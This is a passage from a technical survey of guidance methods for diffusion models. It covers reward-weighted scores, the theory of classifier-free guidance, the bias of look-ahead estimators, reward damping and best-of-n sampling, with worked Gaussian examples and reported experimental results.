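| 2 | 3, 0, 3 | Alternates forever |
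| 1 | 6, −6, 18 | Diverges |

Any κ above 2 gives a final average below 1.5, less than halfway from the data's mean to the best point.

Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient guidance alone cannot reach the global maximum and describe this as a fundamental limit. In this example, though, the limit comes from the update rule. With κ = 1, mixing each new gradient equally with the one used in the previous round would make the process converge to an average of 2, where the reward is 9. With a real network, the drawback of a weak penalty is distribution shift.

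### Retraining on the model's own samples

To remove the penalty, Guo and colleagues retrain the score model after each round on a mixture of the original data and the newest samples. The mean of the model's distribution then moves with the samples, so the next round starts from the improved mean instead of returning to the original one. In the version they analyse, retraining changes only the mean, not the covariance.

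If the penalized maxima also stay within a bounded region, the reward of the average sample approaches the highest reward anywhere in the subspace. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap shrinks as 1/K, where K is the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds roughly halves it. The original data's weight in the mixture also falls as the planned number of rounds grows, to about 2 percent with 100 rounds.

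This rate is measured in gradient evaluations, not generated samples. The proof requires each batch average to be very accurate, and for 100 rounds its batch-size formula gives more than 10 million samples for the last batch. Batches this large are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments used batches of 32.

The retrained model's samples can end up far from the original data. In the one-dimensional example, a reward that peaked at 50 would move the samples to 50. This still counts as success under the theorem, because its only test of realism is whether samples lie in the subspace.

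### The reward of the average sample

Both theorems describe the reward of the average sample, which can be very different from the average reward of the samples. Suppose half the data points are at −1 and half at 1, and the reward is −x². Their average is 0, which has the highest possible reward, 0, but every data point has a reward of −1. When the reward is concave, the reward of the average sample is never lower than the average reward, so the theorems' figure can overstate how well the samples score.

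A linear score model would also replace those two clusters with a single bell curve centred on 0, where there are no data. The theorems therefore can't show whether guidance preserves separate modes. Even for Gaussian data, the samples do not follow the tilted distribution. Each round conditions on a label, so the samples vary less than draws from that distribution would, as in the bell-curve example.

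The concavity assumption excludes most neural-network rewards, which can have many local peaks where a gradient method may stop. The theorems also assume that f is the reward the user wants. If f is a learned proxy, retraining moves the model toward the proxy's maximum, where the proxy may greatly overestimate the true reward. The penalty in the frozen version gives some protection by keeping samples near the data, where the proxy is likely to be more accurate, but Guo and colleagues prove nothing about the true reward when f is a proxy.

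### A simulation and an image test

The simulation uses 65,536 points like those in Yuan and colleagues' simulation, again with d = 16 and D = 64. The reward is 10 − (θ·x − 3)², which has a maximum of 10. The score network is a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters, so the experiment goes beyond the linear models in the theorems.

In the comparison of guidance terms, the part of θ that pointed off the subspace was nine times as long as the part along it, so leaving the subspace was by far the easiest way to change the reward. The naive method in this test multiplied g by the same gap between target and predicted reward as the look-ahead method, but left out the Jacobian. Its samples strayed much farther from the subspace. Since the two methods otherwise had the same form, this is good evidence that the Jacobian helps even when the score is only approximate.

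With the frozen model, the reward levelled off below 10, and most samples stayed near the original data. With retraining, the reward reached 10, but the samples moved outside the region of the original data. They also drifted farther off the subspace as retraining continued, although less with the Jacobian than without it. Each round of retraining made only one small update on 32 new samples, far less than the theorem assumes.

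For the image test, Guo and colleagues used the frozen-model procedure with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ImageNet class names as prompts. The reward was artificial, built the same way as in Yuan and colleagues' image test. It rose over the rounds and then levelled off, at a higher value when the target was higher. Meanwhile, the pictures changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to increasingly abstract, stylized images.

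A faulty proxy can't explain this change, because the guidance used the same reward function that measured success. The guidance raised the intended reward while making the images less realistic. The theorem on subspaces does not rule this out, since photographs do not fill a flat subspace, and a sample can stay in such a subspace while moving far from the data. The Jacobian also made sampling slower. A round took 15.8 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds without guidance.

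### Curved data and imperfect networks

Realistic data are more likely to lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, than a flat subspace. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that Tweedie's prediction and its Jacobian still work there when the noise is small. The prediction approximates the nearest point on the manifold, and the Jacobian approximates projection onto the directions along it. One of their methods uses the Jacobian to remove the part of the gradient that points off the manifold, takes a step, and denoises the result to bring it back to the manifold.

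The method doesn't need a concave objective, but it guarantees only a point near the manifold where no small move along the manifold would improve the objective much, and this point may be a poor local optimum. It also needs both the score and its Jacobian to be accurate everywhere near the manifold, which Kharitenko and colleagues call a rather strong assumption. They tested the method on planning control inputs for a simulated car and a double pendulum, starting from the best recorded trajectory. With the resulting inputs, the true system followed the desired path much more closely than that trajectory had. The method returns one optimized output and does not sample from a distribution. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) keeps the guided sampling process and analyses it as approximate projected gradient ascent, on convex sets as well as smooth manifolds.

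Other work tries to correct samples that guidance has pushed off course. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to estimate which sampling step a noisy sample belongs to. Off-course samples tend to look as if they belong to the wrong step, so the method adds a gradient that raises the probability the network gives to the correct one.

One test of the correction deliberately added noise during image generation and measured the damage by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is lower for better images. With mild corruption, the correction reduced FID from 193.6 to 120.9. With severe corruption, the best setting only reduced it from 410.1 to 361.2, so the correction works much better on small deviations than on large ones.

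The accuracy of the look-ahead prediction also depends on what the network learned to output. Most diffusion models predict the noise, and Tweedie's formula then divides by αₜ to recover the clean sample. Early in sampling, αₜ is close to zero, so the division amplifies errors in the predicted noise. At αₜ = 0.1, the resulting error in x̂₀ is about ten times as large. A network that predicts the clean sample directly avoids this amplification.

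Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, tested the difference on data from two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. They trained networks that differed only in what they predicted, then applied strong DPS guidance. When the network predicted the clean sample, 93.3 percent of samples stayed close to the lines. The figure was 0.5 percent when it predicted the noise and 21.5 percent when it predicted the difference between the clean sample and the noise.

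They then guided existing image models toward 143 bird species and judged the results with a separate classifier. Under strong guidance, the noise-predicting model produced the requested species 29.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.0 percent for the clean-image model. But its images were less like real photographs of those species, with an FID of 36.7 against 30.6, and many repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds. The two models differ in architecture, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the prediction target than the experiment with crossed lines.

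## Guidance built from the difference of two scores

For most rewards, look-ahead guidance only approximates the guidance that exact tilting needs, but a network can learn the exact guidance from data. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Yuchen Jiao, Yuxin Chen and Gen Li train a second diffusion model on reward-weighted data and steer with the difference between its score and the original model's. They prove that this raises the average reward for almost any data distribution, without the linear score model that Guo and colleagues assumed. Classifier-free guidance is a special case, so the theorem also identifies a quantity that classifier-free guidance improves.

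### Learning a second score

Let r(x) be a reward that is always positive. Multiplying each item's probability by its reward gives the reward-weighted distribution

pʳ(x) = r(x) · p(x) / E[r],

where E[r] is the average reward in the data. If r is the exponential of λ times some other reward, this is the tilted distribution. To learn its score, the developer runs ordinary diffusion training on the original data but multiplies each item's loss by its reward. The sampler then follows

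∇ log pₜ(x) + w · [∇ log pₜʳ(x) − ∇ log pₜ(x)].

With exact scores, w = 0 gives the base distribution and w = 1 gives the reward-weighted one. Larger values extrapolate beyond it.

The user can change w without retraining. Training is also simple, because each step uses a single noise level, whereas fine-tuning by reinforcement learning often has to simulate whole sampling runs. But each new reward requires training a new score, which look-ahead guidance avoids.

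### Why the average reward rises

Suppose the sampler has reached a noisy sample x. Let Rₜ(x) be the average reward of the finished samples if it continues without guidance. By Bayes' rule, Rₜ(x) = E[r] · pₜʳ(x)/pₜ(x), and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇ log Rₜ(x) = ∇ log pₜʳ(x) − ∇ log pₜ(x).

The difference between the scores therefore points in the direction in which the expected final reward grows fastest.

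Without guidance, Rₜ stays constant on average during sampling, because it is already the best forecast of the final reward. Guidance adds a push of w ∇ log Rₜ. This changes the forecast at a rate equal to the push times the gradient of Rₜ, which is w Rₜ ‖∇ log Rₜ‖². Adding up these changes over the whole run gives the theorem:

guided average − unguided average = ∫ w · E[Rₜ(xₜ) · ‖∇ log pₜʳ(xₜ) − ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)‖²] dτ.

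The expectation is over guided sampling paths, and τ is sampling time, scaled so that the sampler adds noise at a constant rate. Every factor on the right is positive or zero, so guidance with w > 0 never lowers the average reward.

The theorem holds for any starting noise, but the reward rises only on average over the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step, so individual samples may not improve. In the idealized process, this fresh noise erases all influence of the starting point on the unguided result.

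### A case with an exact answer

Suppose the data distribution is N(0,1) and the reward is exp(βx). The reward-weighted distribution is then N(β,1), which becomes N(αₜβ,1) after noising. At every noise level, the base score is −x and the reward-weighted score is −x + αₜβ. They differ by αₜβ, so the guidance term is wαₜβ. This is the exact term for tilting the data distribution by exp(λx) with λ = wβ, so the output is N(wβ,1).

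The average of exp(βx) over that distribution is exp(β²/2 + wβ²). For β = 1, it is 1.65 without guidance, 4.48 at w = 1 and 12.2 at w = 2. The integral gives the same increase. If u = αₜ², the squared score difference is β²u, the average of Rₜ is exp(β²/2 + wβ²u), and dτ = du/u. The integral becomes

∫₀¹ wβ² exp(β²/2 + wβ²u) du = exp(β²/2) · (exp(wβ²) − 1),

which is the guided average minus the unguided one.

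The example also shows a practical use for a large w. Weighting the training data by exp(βx) reduces its effective sample size, by the usual measure, to a fraction exp(−β²) of the data, which is 37 percent at β = 1 and about 0.01 percent at β = 3. Training at β = 1 and sampling at w = 3 produces N(3,1), as does training at β = 3 and sampling at w = 1, but the second score is much easier to learn at β = 1. With other data the two outputs would generally differ, because extrapolating from a weak tilt does not usually reproduce a stronger one.

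### What the guarantee leaves open

The reward must be positive, because negative rewards would produce negative probabilities in the reward-weighted distribution. If the reward has a lower limit, the developer can add a constant to make it positive. This weakens the guidance but keeps the guarantee, since raising the average of r + 10 also raises the average of r. A reward such as −(x − 2)² has no lower limit, so Jiao, Chen and Li use exp(βr) instead of r.

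The theorem then guarantees that the average of exp(βr) rises, but the average of r could still fall. Suppose that β = 1 and every unguided sample has a reward of 1. If guidance gave half the samples a reward of 3 and the other half −2, the average of exp(r) would rise from 2.7 to 10.1, while the average reward would fall from 1 to 0.5. The average of r must rise at w = 1, where the sampler follows the exact tilt, but the theorem does not rule out a fall at other values of w.

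The theorem also does not compare two positive values of w. Raising w increases one factor in the integral but also changes the paths over which the expectation runs. Going from w = 1 to w = 2 could therefore lower the average reward, though not below the unguided average.

The formula also assumes exact scores and infinitely small steps. Jiao, Chen and Li bound how far the output of an N-step sampler can be from the ideal output. The main terms grow as w²/N and as w² times the squared score error, so for large w, doubling w requires roughly four times as many steps and half the score error to keep the same bound. The score error here is averaged over the points the guided sampler visits. Training instead minimizes the error on noised data, and the two errors can differ greatly under strong guidance.

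The tests of the reward-guided sampler used only small artificial datasets with exact scores. In one, the data clustered around −1 and 1, and the reward was −(x − 2)². At w = 1 and above, the samples gathered around 2, far from most of the data. In the other, the data were 1,000 points along a two-dimensional spiral, and the reward was higher in a vertical band across it. As w increased, nearly all samples ended up in the band. These results agree with the theory, but they don't show how well a network can learn the second score for images.

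### What classifier-free guidance improves

Classifier-free guidance at w = 1 is plain conditional sampling. To analyse larger values, Jiao, Chen and Li replace the reward with a cost, 1/p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that sample x belongs to the requested class c. Weighting p(x | c) by this cost gives p(x | c)/p(c | x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x). The cost-weighted distribution is therefore the unconditional distribution, whose score the model has already learned. Guidance with w above 1 pushes samples away from this distribution. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that the average of 1/p(c | x) over guided samples is never higher than under plain conditioning.

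That average is very sensitive to rare bad samples. For exact conditional sampling of data with any noise, it equals 1/p(c), so with a thousand equally common classes it is 1,000, however distinct the classes are. For two equally common classes, N(3,1) and N(−3,1), the average of 1/p(c | x) over samples from N(3,1) is 2, even though nearly every sample has a class probability close to 1. Half of the excess over 1 comes from samples below −3, which are about one in a billion. Guidance could remove most of that excess without visibly changing the samples.

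The theorem also allows individual samples to get worse, and some did in two experiments. In one, the requested class was an equal mixture of N(1,1) and N(−1,1), and the competing class was N(0,1). The probability of the requested class is lowest at 0, where it is 0.38, and rises in both directions, so guidance pushes samples away from 0. In 10,000 trials at each guidance scale w, with guided and unguided runs starting from the same noise, the average of 1/p(c | x) fell as w rose, but some guided samples had a lower class probability than their unguided counterparts.

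The other experiment used a pretrained diffusion model to generate 20 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a separate classifier to measure the class probabilities. As before, the average of 1/p(c | x) fell steadily as w rose, which is more than the theorem guarantees, while the share of images that improved stayed below 100 percent at every scale. Bad images again dominated the average. At w = 1.2, the worst 10 percent of guided images contributed about 98 percent as much to it as the worst 30 percent. Guidance improved the metric mainly by reducing the number or severity of clear failures.

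Guidance does improve every sample under narrower assumptions. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that guidance raises the probability of the requested class along every sampling path if each class is a single Gaussian, all classes have the same covariance, and some regularity conditions hold. The mixture experiment falls outside this result because its requested class had two clusters. The paper also shows that guidance makes the output less diverse, measured by entropy, but only for a sampler that adds no fresh noise.

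### Which distribution guidance samples

At any one noise level, the guided score is the score of pₜ(x) · pₜ(c | x)^w. The finished samples need not follow the same formula without noise, p(x) · p(c | x)^w, which is known as the *powered distribution*. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* with an example that they solve exactly. Raising a distribution to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first, so the guided scores at successive noise levels do not describe the gradual noising of any one distribution.

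Their example also shows that the choice of sampler matters. The usual stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while a deterministic one adds none and follows the score half as strongly. Without guidance, both produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran let the unconditional data be N(0,2) and the conditional data N(0,1). All the guided outputs are then bell curves around 0, but their variances differ:

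| w | Powered distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

For large w, the stochastic sampler's variance is about half that of the powered distribution. (The paper's text has "twice", but its formulas give half.) The deterministic sampler's variance halves each time w increases by 1.

The theorem on the average of 1/p(c | x) would not reveal this collapse. In this example p(c | x) is highest at x = 0, so a sampler that always returned 0 would have the lowest possible average.

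Bradley and Nakkiran also explain that, with infinitely small steps, the stochastic sampler is instead equivalent to alternating between two operations. One is a deterministic denoising step toward the plain conditional distribution. The other is a step of *Langevin dynamics*, a procedure that follows a score while adding noise and, given enough time, converges to the distribution with that score. Here that distribution is a noised powered distribution with exponent 2w − 1. The sampler doesn't converge to it because it takes only one Langevin step before the noise level changes.

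Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive a formula for the deterministic sampler's output:

output(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^w · exp(−½ w(w − 1) D(x)).

D(x) adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that ends at x, weighted by the noise rate. For w above 1, the last factor makes a sample rarer if its path crossed regions where the two scores differ greatly. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the difference grows with distance from 0, so the factor makes samples in the tails rarer. When the scores differ by the same amount everywhere, as with N(0,1) data and the reward exp(βx), the factor is constant and has no effect, which is why guidance produced the exact tilt there.

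Squared score differences also make up the integral for the gain in reward. The two formulas concern different samplers, so they do not give an exact trade-off. But both suggest that guidance can raise the reward most where the two scores differ most, and that the distortion of the distribution comes from uneven differences.

### Exaggerated features and lost variety

Guidance can change where samples fall within a class even when the class probability is the same throughout it. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) consider two classes that occupy separate intervals, one on each side of zero. Every point in the requested interval has a class probability of 1, so the powered distribution is the same for every positive w. Yet they prove that strong guidance concentrates the deterministic sampler's output in a region at the end of the interval farthest from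 the other class. This region shrinks as w grows, and the probability that a sample falls outside it decreases exponentially with w.

They prove a similar result for two equally common classes with data from N(1,1) and N(−1,1). For large w, nearly all samples for the class centred on 1 are above √w. At w = 100 that threshold is 10, while the powered distribution peaks near 2.5. The samples are clearly in the right class but far from typical of it.

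In these examples the unconditional model captures everything the conditional one does, and more. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the reverse is true of real models, since images generated without a condition are usually much worse. They therefore model the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian, and the conditional distribution as several Gaussians with the same covariance, arranged at equal distances around the centre of the unconditional one. This setup also covers *autoguidance*, in which a weaker version of the conditional model replaces the unconditional one.

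They find the exact output of the deterministic sampler. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre and its variance by w, then reweights the result toward the sample that the model produces when the starting noise is zero. The scaling exaggerates each cluster's distinguishing features, and the reweighting reduces variety. With a single cluster, the reweighting exactly cancels the extra variance, which gives the shifted bell curve of the N(0,1) example.

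With two clusters at −3 and 3 and an unconditional model of N(0,1), guidance at w = 3 moves the clusters to around −9 and 9 and skews each one inward. Each cluster still holds half the samples. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove a general limit on the concentration around the zero-noise sample, and they observe exaggeration and a limited loss of variety in large pretrained image models.

The cost theorem has an analogue here, with cost q(x)/p(x | c), where q is the cruder unconditional model. Its guarantee is only as useful as this comparison between the two models. In the two-cluster example, the ratio falls as samples move farther from 0, so the exaggeration is an improvement by this measure.

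Distortions found in one dimension may shrink as the number of dimensions grows. According to Jiang and Ma's summary, Pavasovic and colleagues proved in 2025 that classifier-free guidance recovers the plain conditional distribution in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, and worked out how the mean and variance depart from it when the number is finite. But if exact guidance hardly changed the output, the large improvements that people see in images would have to come from something the limit leaves out, such as errors in the networks.

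### Whether guided samples stay on the support

A distorted distribution may still consist of realistic samples. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy, 2026) proves that with exact scores, guided samples converge to the support of the requested class for every w of at least 1. The result holds for both samplers and from any starting point. It requires the classes to occupy non-overlapping, bounded convex regions with nonzero volume, and the requested class to have a density above some positive minimum throughout its region.

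The proof treats sampling as a balance of forces. Each class has an average, taken over its clean items that could have produced the current noisy sample. Guidance pulls the sample toward the requested class's average with strength w and pushes it away from the averages of all classes with total strength w − 1, divided according to how likely each class is given the sample. If the sample already looks like the requested class, the push cancels all but one unit of the pull, leaving plain conditional sampling. If it looks like another class, the push moves it away from that class and toward the requested one. Convexity ensures that the requested class's average lies inside that class's region, and the pull grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

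The theorem also covers samplers with finite steps if the steps are small enough and get shorter toward the end. A larger w may require smaller steps. In simulations with two-dimensional shapes, samples reached the right region even when the regions were not convex, a case the proof does not cover.

Cao and colleagues infer that implausible samples come from score errors or coarse steps, not from guidance itself. Chidambaram and colleagues' analysis supports the claim about score errors. In their interval example, the guided path first moves past the end of the interval, into a region where noised data are very rare, and then returns. Such a region contributes little to the training loss, so the network's errors there can be large while its average error stays small. Chidambaram and colleagues construct an example in which these errors stop the path from returning, and nearly all samples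 end up outside the support.

More accurate training does little to keep samples within the support in that example. For an average squared score error of ε, samples leave the support once w exceeds a threshold that grows roughly as √(log log(1/ε)). Reducing ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises this expression only from 1.6 to 2.3. This is a worst case, because the construction places the errors where they do the most harm. As a rule of thumb for real models, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest guidance scale at which sampling paths do not swing outward and come back.

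Cao and colleagues' theorem is also weak evidence about photographs. A convex region that contains two pictures of dogs must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure. Image categories also overlap, and realistic images probably lie near thin curved surfaces with no volume. Cao and colleagues point out that the compressed representations many image models use may form simpler clusters. Even where the theorem applies, a sampler can satisfy it by returning only the extreme end of an interval.

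### Choosing the scale at each step

If the networks were exact, no guidance scale could match the conditional distribution better than w = 1. In practice, moderate guidance often makes generated images more like real ones. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues take this as a sign that guidance corrects errors in the network (*Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, 2025). They train a small second network to choose how much correction to apply, which can depend on the noise level and on the class or caption.

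This method trains the guidance scale and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. It adds a large amount of noise to a real image, partly removes the noise with guidance, and compares the result with the same image at the lower noise level. Training adjusts the scale until the two match as closely as possible in distribution. If guidance distorts the partly denoised images, the mismatch increases, so training does not always lead to stronger guidance.

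The table gives results for 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier classifies individual images confidently and the images cover many classes.

| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 4.46 | 43.5 |
| Constant w = 1.25 | 2.40 | 66.7 |
| w = 1.95 at middle noise levels only | 2.11 | 71.6 |
| Learned for each noise level | 2.07 | 76.7 |
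| Learned for each noise level and class | 1.99 | 73.6 |

Most of the gain comes from using guidance at all, and much of the rest comes from leaving it out at the highest and lowest noise levels. Learning the scale adds a little more. The best scale varied widely between classes. The learned scale gave no extra guidance for prairie chickens but strong guidance over a wide range of noise levels for paintbrushes. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, a constant scale did not help, but the learned one reduced FID from 2.44 to 2.10.

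Training always starts from noised real images. During sampling, however, earlier guided steps have already moved the sample, perhaps to regions that noised real images seldom reach. The learned scale may therefore be wrong where strong guidance does the most damage.

Jiang and Ma derive a guidance schedule from their formula instead of training one. Standard noise schedules remove noise up to about a hundred times faster at some steps than at others, so a constant w gives far more weight to the noisiest steps. Their schedule compensates for this and reduces guidance near the end, where score errors have more effect. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, it gave a better balance between variety and image quality at high guidance strengths, with less of the oversaturated colour that strong guidance tends to cause.

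Galashov and colleagues also trained the scale to increase a reward. They used the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption according to a network trained on pairs of images and text. Because maximizing this score alone could lead to reward hacking, they kept the original matching objective and added the reward to it. They tested the method on a text-to-image model with 1.05 billion parameters:

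| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 24.7 | 0.278 |
| Constant w = 8.5 | 31.2 | 0.306 |
| Learned scale | 18.0 | 0.295 |
| Learned scale with CLIP reward | 28.4 | 0.306 |

Without the reward, the learned scale improved both measures compared with no guidance. Adding the reward raised the CLIP score to that of the constant scale, but made FID worse than with no guidance. FID was still somewhat better than with the constant scale, though Galashov and colleagues had picked that scale by hand, and another constant might have come closer to the learned scale's results. The CLIP score was both the training reward and the measure of success, so these figures do not show whether people would judge the images a better match for their captions.

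## Guiding an image model with a few look-ahead samples

Most methods avoid training a second score for every reward and instead estimate the guidance during sampling. The exact guidance term for tilting is ∇ log h, where h is the *Doob h-function*:

h(x, t) = E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ = x].

The *plug-in estimator* draws k of the finished samples that the current noisy sample might become, called look-ahead samples, and replaces h with the average of their exponentiated rewards:

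ĥ(x, t) = (1/k) · [exp(λ r(x₀⁽¹⁾)) + … + exp(λ r(x₀⁽ᵏ⁾))].

The sampler has to generate every look-ahead sample and then differentiate its reward with respect to x. This takes a lot of compute, so k is small and often 1.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that this estimate can cause reward over-optimization by itself. Their examples use bell curves, exact scores and the reward the user wants, so neither a faulty proxy nor a badly trained network can be the cause.

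### Why one look-ahead sample pushes too hard

With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the guidance becomes the gradient of λ r(x₀⁽¹⁾). Over many small steps, the randomness of the look-ahead samples averages out, so the sampler follows λ times the gradient of the *average* reward of the possible finished samples. Exact guidance instead follows the gradient of the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, which depends mostly on the highest-reward samples. Early in sampling, the possible outcomes still vary widely, and some would score well without much help. Exact guidance accounts for this, whereas one-sample guidance pushes to raise the reward across all outcomes.

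Suppose the data distribution is N(0,1) and the reward is −(x − 3)². Given xₜ, the finished sample has mean αₜxₜ and variance 1 − αₜ². The guidance terms are

exact: 2λαₜ(3 − αₜxₜ) / (1 + 2λ(1 − αₜ²))

one look-ahead sample, on average: 2λαₜ(3 − αₜxₜ).

At λ = 1, the one-sample term is three times too strong at the start of sampling and correct only at the end. Differentiating the reward of Tweedie's prediction gives the same term here, so that kind of look-ahead guidance has the same bias.

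Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the Gaussian case exactly for a deterministic sampler. In this example, one-sample guidance produces a bell curve with variance e^(−2λ) and mean

3 · √(πλ) · e^(−λ) · erfi(√λ),

where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. The exact tilt has mean 6λ/(1 + 2λ) and variance 1/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 1 they compare as follows:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL from base | Reward − KL |
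|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Exact tilt | 2 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.22 | −3.55 |
| One look-ahead sample | 3.23 | 0.14 | −0.19 | 5.78 | −5.97 |

The tilt stops at 2 because values near 3 are rare in the data, where only about one in 740 exceeds 3. One-sample guidance goes past the best possible value, and its samples vary far less. Someone who measured only the reward would prefer these samples to those from the tilt. On the objective that tilting maximizes, they score much worse than the tilt's samples but still better than unguided ones.

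Guidance can also reduce the reward itself. A larger λ never lowers the average reward under exact tilting, but with one-sample guidance in this example, the average reward falls as λ rises from about 0.9 to about 2.2, because the samples move further past 3. At λ = 2, their mean is 3.84 and their average reward is −0.72, compared with −0.56 for the exact tilt. They are also less realistic than samples from the exact tilt.

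How far the samples overshoot depends on the sampler. For a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the same calculation gives a mean of 2.59 and a variance of 0.25 at λ = 1. That mean is still past the tilt's, but this sampler's mean doesn't exceed 3 at any λ. Another variant follows the deterministic path from xₜ to its end instead of drawing a random finished sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that its mean never overshoots either, but its variance collapses. In this example, the mean is 2.87 and the variance is 0.002.

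In practice, a different error partly offsets the bias. The deterministic sampler reaches the tilt, even with the true h-function, only if h is defined by a random process whose finished samples are independent of the starting noise. That process needs unlimited randomness at the start, so practitioners use a less random one. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for Gaussian data, the less random process makes exact guidance too weak, leaving the samples' mean short of the tilt's and their variance too large.

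The bias disappears when the reward is linear. For r(x) = x and N(0,1) data, every look-ahead sample gives the same gradient, so one sample is enough for exact guidance.

### More look-ahead samples, or a gentler start

An obvious remedy is to draw more look-ahead samples. For Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that increasing their number from 1 to k moves the output distribution by at most a constant times √(log k). They measure this movement by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the furthest any sample must move when one distribution is rearranged into the other in the way that makes this largest move as small as possible. Doubling the bound requires raising k to the fourth power, for example from 8 look-ahead samples to 4,096.

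The bound is weaker evidence against small values of k than it may seem. In the example at λ = 1, the proof's argument allows eight look-ahead samples to move an output by up to about 1.6, more than the 1.23 between the two means. The bound does rule out an exact match at any finite k, because the tilt has wider tails and is infinitely far from the one-sample result by this measure, but that mismatch could be confined to very rare samples. Simulations with bell curves are stronger evidence, since eight look-ahead samples still left the output much too concentrated.

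*Steepest Guidance* (2026) explains that the problem is hard to avoid because the guidance uses the logarithm of h. An average of k exponentiated rewards is an unbiased estimate of h, but its logarithm is generally a biased estimate of log h. The paper also shows that the REINFORCE estimator, which does not require the reward's gradient, can be heavily biased even where the plug-in estimator is unbiased. REINFORCE estimates ∇h by weighting each look-ahead sample by its exponentiated reward, then divides by an estimate of h. If a single sample is used for both estimates, its weight cancels and the guidance averages to zero.

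*Reward damping* corrects the bias without more look-ahead samples. It replaces λ with a strength that changes during sampling,

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ),

where vₜ is the variance of the finished sample given the current noisy one. In the example vₜ is 1 − αₜ², so at λ = 1 the strength starts at 1/3 and rises to 1. This makes one-sample guidance average exactly the right term, and the output is the tilt N(2, 1/3). Guo and colleagues' guidance for Gaussian data includes the same correction, because tilting by −λ(x − 3)² is the same as conditioning on a label of 3 with noise variance 1/(2λ).

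The correction is exact only when the data has equal variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic. In other cases, the user chooses a value σ for the spread of the data and adjusts it until the results look right. In simulations with a reward with two separate peaks, one-sample guidance crowded the samples around the peaks, and damping only partly fixed this.

### Guidance cannot choose between distant modes

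The bell-curve example has only one mode. When the data have several modes, guidance can also fail by leaving samples in the wrong one. In an example from Dandapanthula and Boffi, half the data come from N(5,1) and half from N(−5,1), and the reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Exact tilting puts a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) of the samples on the positive side, which is 99.3 percent at λ = 5.

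Plug-in guidance leaves the split at 50 percent for any finite k. The reward is flat on each side of zero, so its gradient is zero at every look-ahead sample. Moving the noisy sample to the right makes a positive outcome more likely, and h reflects this. But a tiny move leaves each look-ahead sample on the same side of zero, so the estimated guidance is zero.

Best-of-n solves this problem by running the sampler n times and keeping the finished sample with the highest reward. It fails only when every run ends on the negative side, so it picks the right mode with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In simulations at λ = 5, a single guided run picked the right mode 50.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for best-of-2 and 99.6 percent for best-of-8.

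Choosing the better mode more often can move the output further from the tilt. At λ = 1, the tilt keeps 27 percent of samples on the negative side. Best-of-2 leaves 25 percent there, but best-of-8 leaves 0.4 percent. To match the tilt at λ = 5, best-of-n would need an n of about 7.

The theorem depends on a reward with no useful gradient. With a smooth reward centred at 3, plug-in guidance did shift samples toward the positive mode, and best-of-n shifted them further. A checkerboard test shows that guidance can still fall short when the reward is smooth. The data fill 18 squares of a two-dimensional checkerboard evenly. The reward is a Gaussian bump with a maximum of 1, and λ is 10. Total variance is the sum of the variances in the two directions:

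| Method | Average reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, 1 look-ahead sample | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, 8 look-ahead samples | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 guided samples | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 guided samples | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4, with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Here many samples stay in distant squares, so guidance gives a lower reward and more variance than the tilt, the opposite of its error in the bell-curve example. Best-of-2 almost removes the discrepancy. Best-of-4 gives a higher reward than the tilt but less than a quarter of its variance, and damping corrects this. The plots also show damped best-of-4 close to the tilt, which is useful evidence because distributions can match in reward and variance and still differ.

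### Tests on a large image model

Dandapanthula and Boffi also steered FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. It is a flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model. They guided only 5 of its 28 sampling steps and rescaled the guidance gradient to a fixed length for stability, so the theory applies only loosely.

For three of the rewards, the results are pictures, four for each setting:

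- **Blueness.** The reward was the average amount of blue minus the averages of red and green. For a prompt about an artist working by candlelight, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue image without the artist or the candles. Damped guidance kept both.
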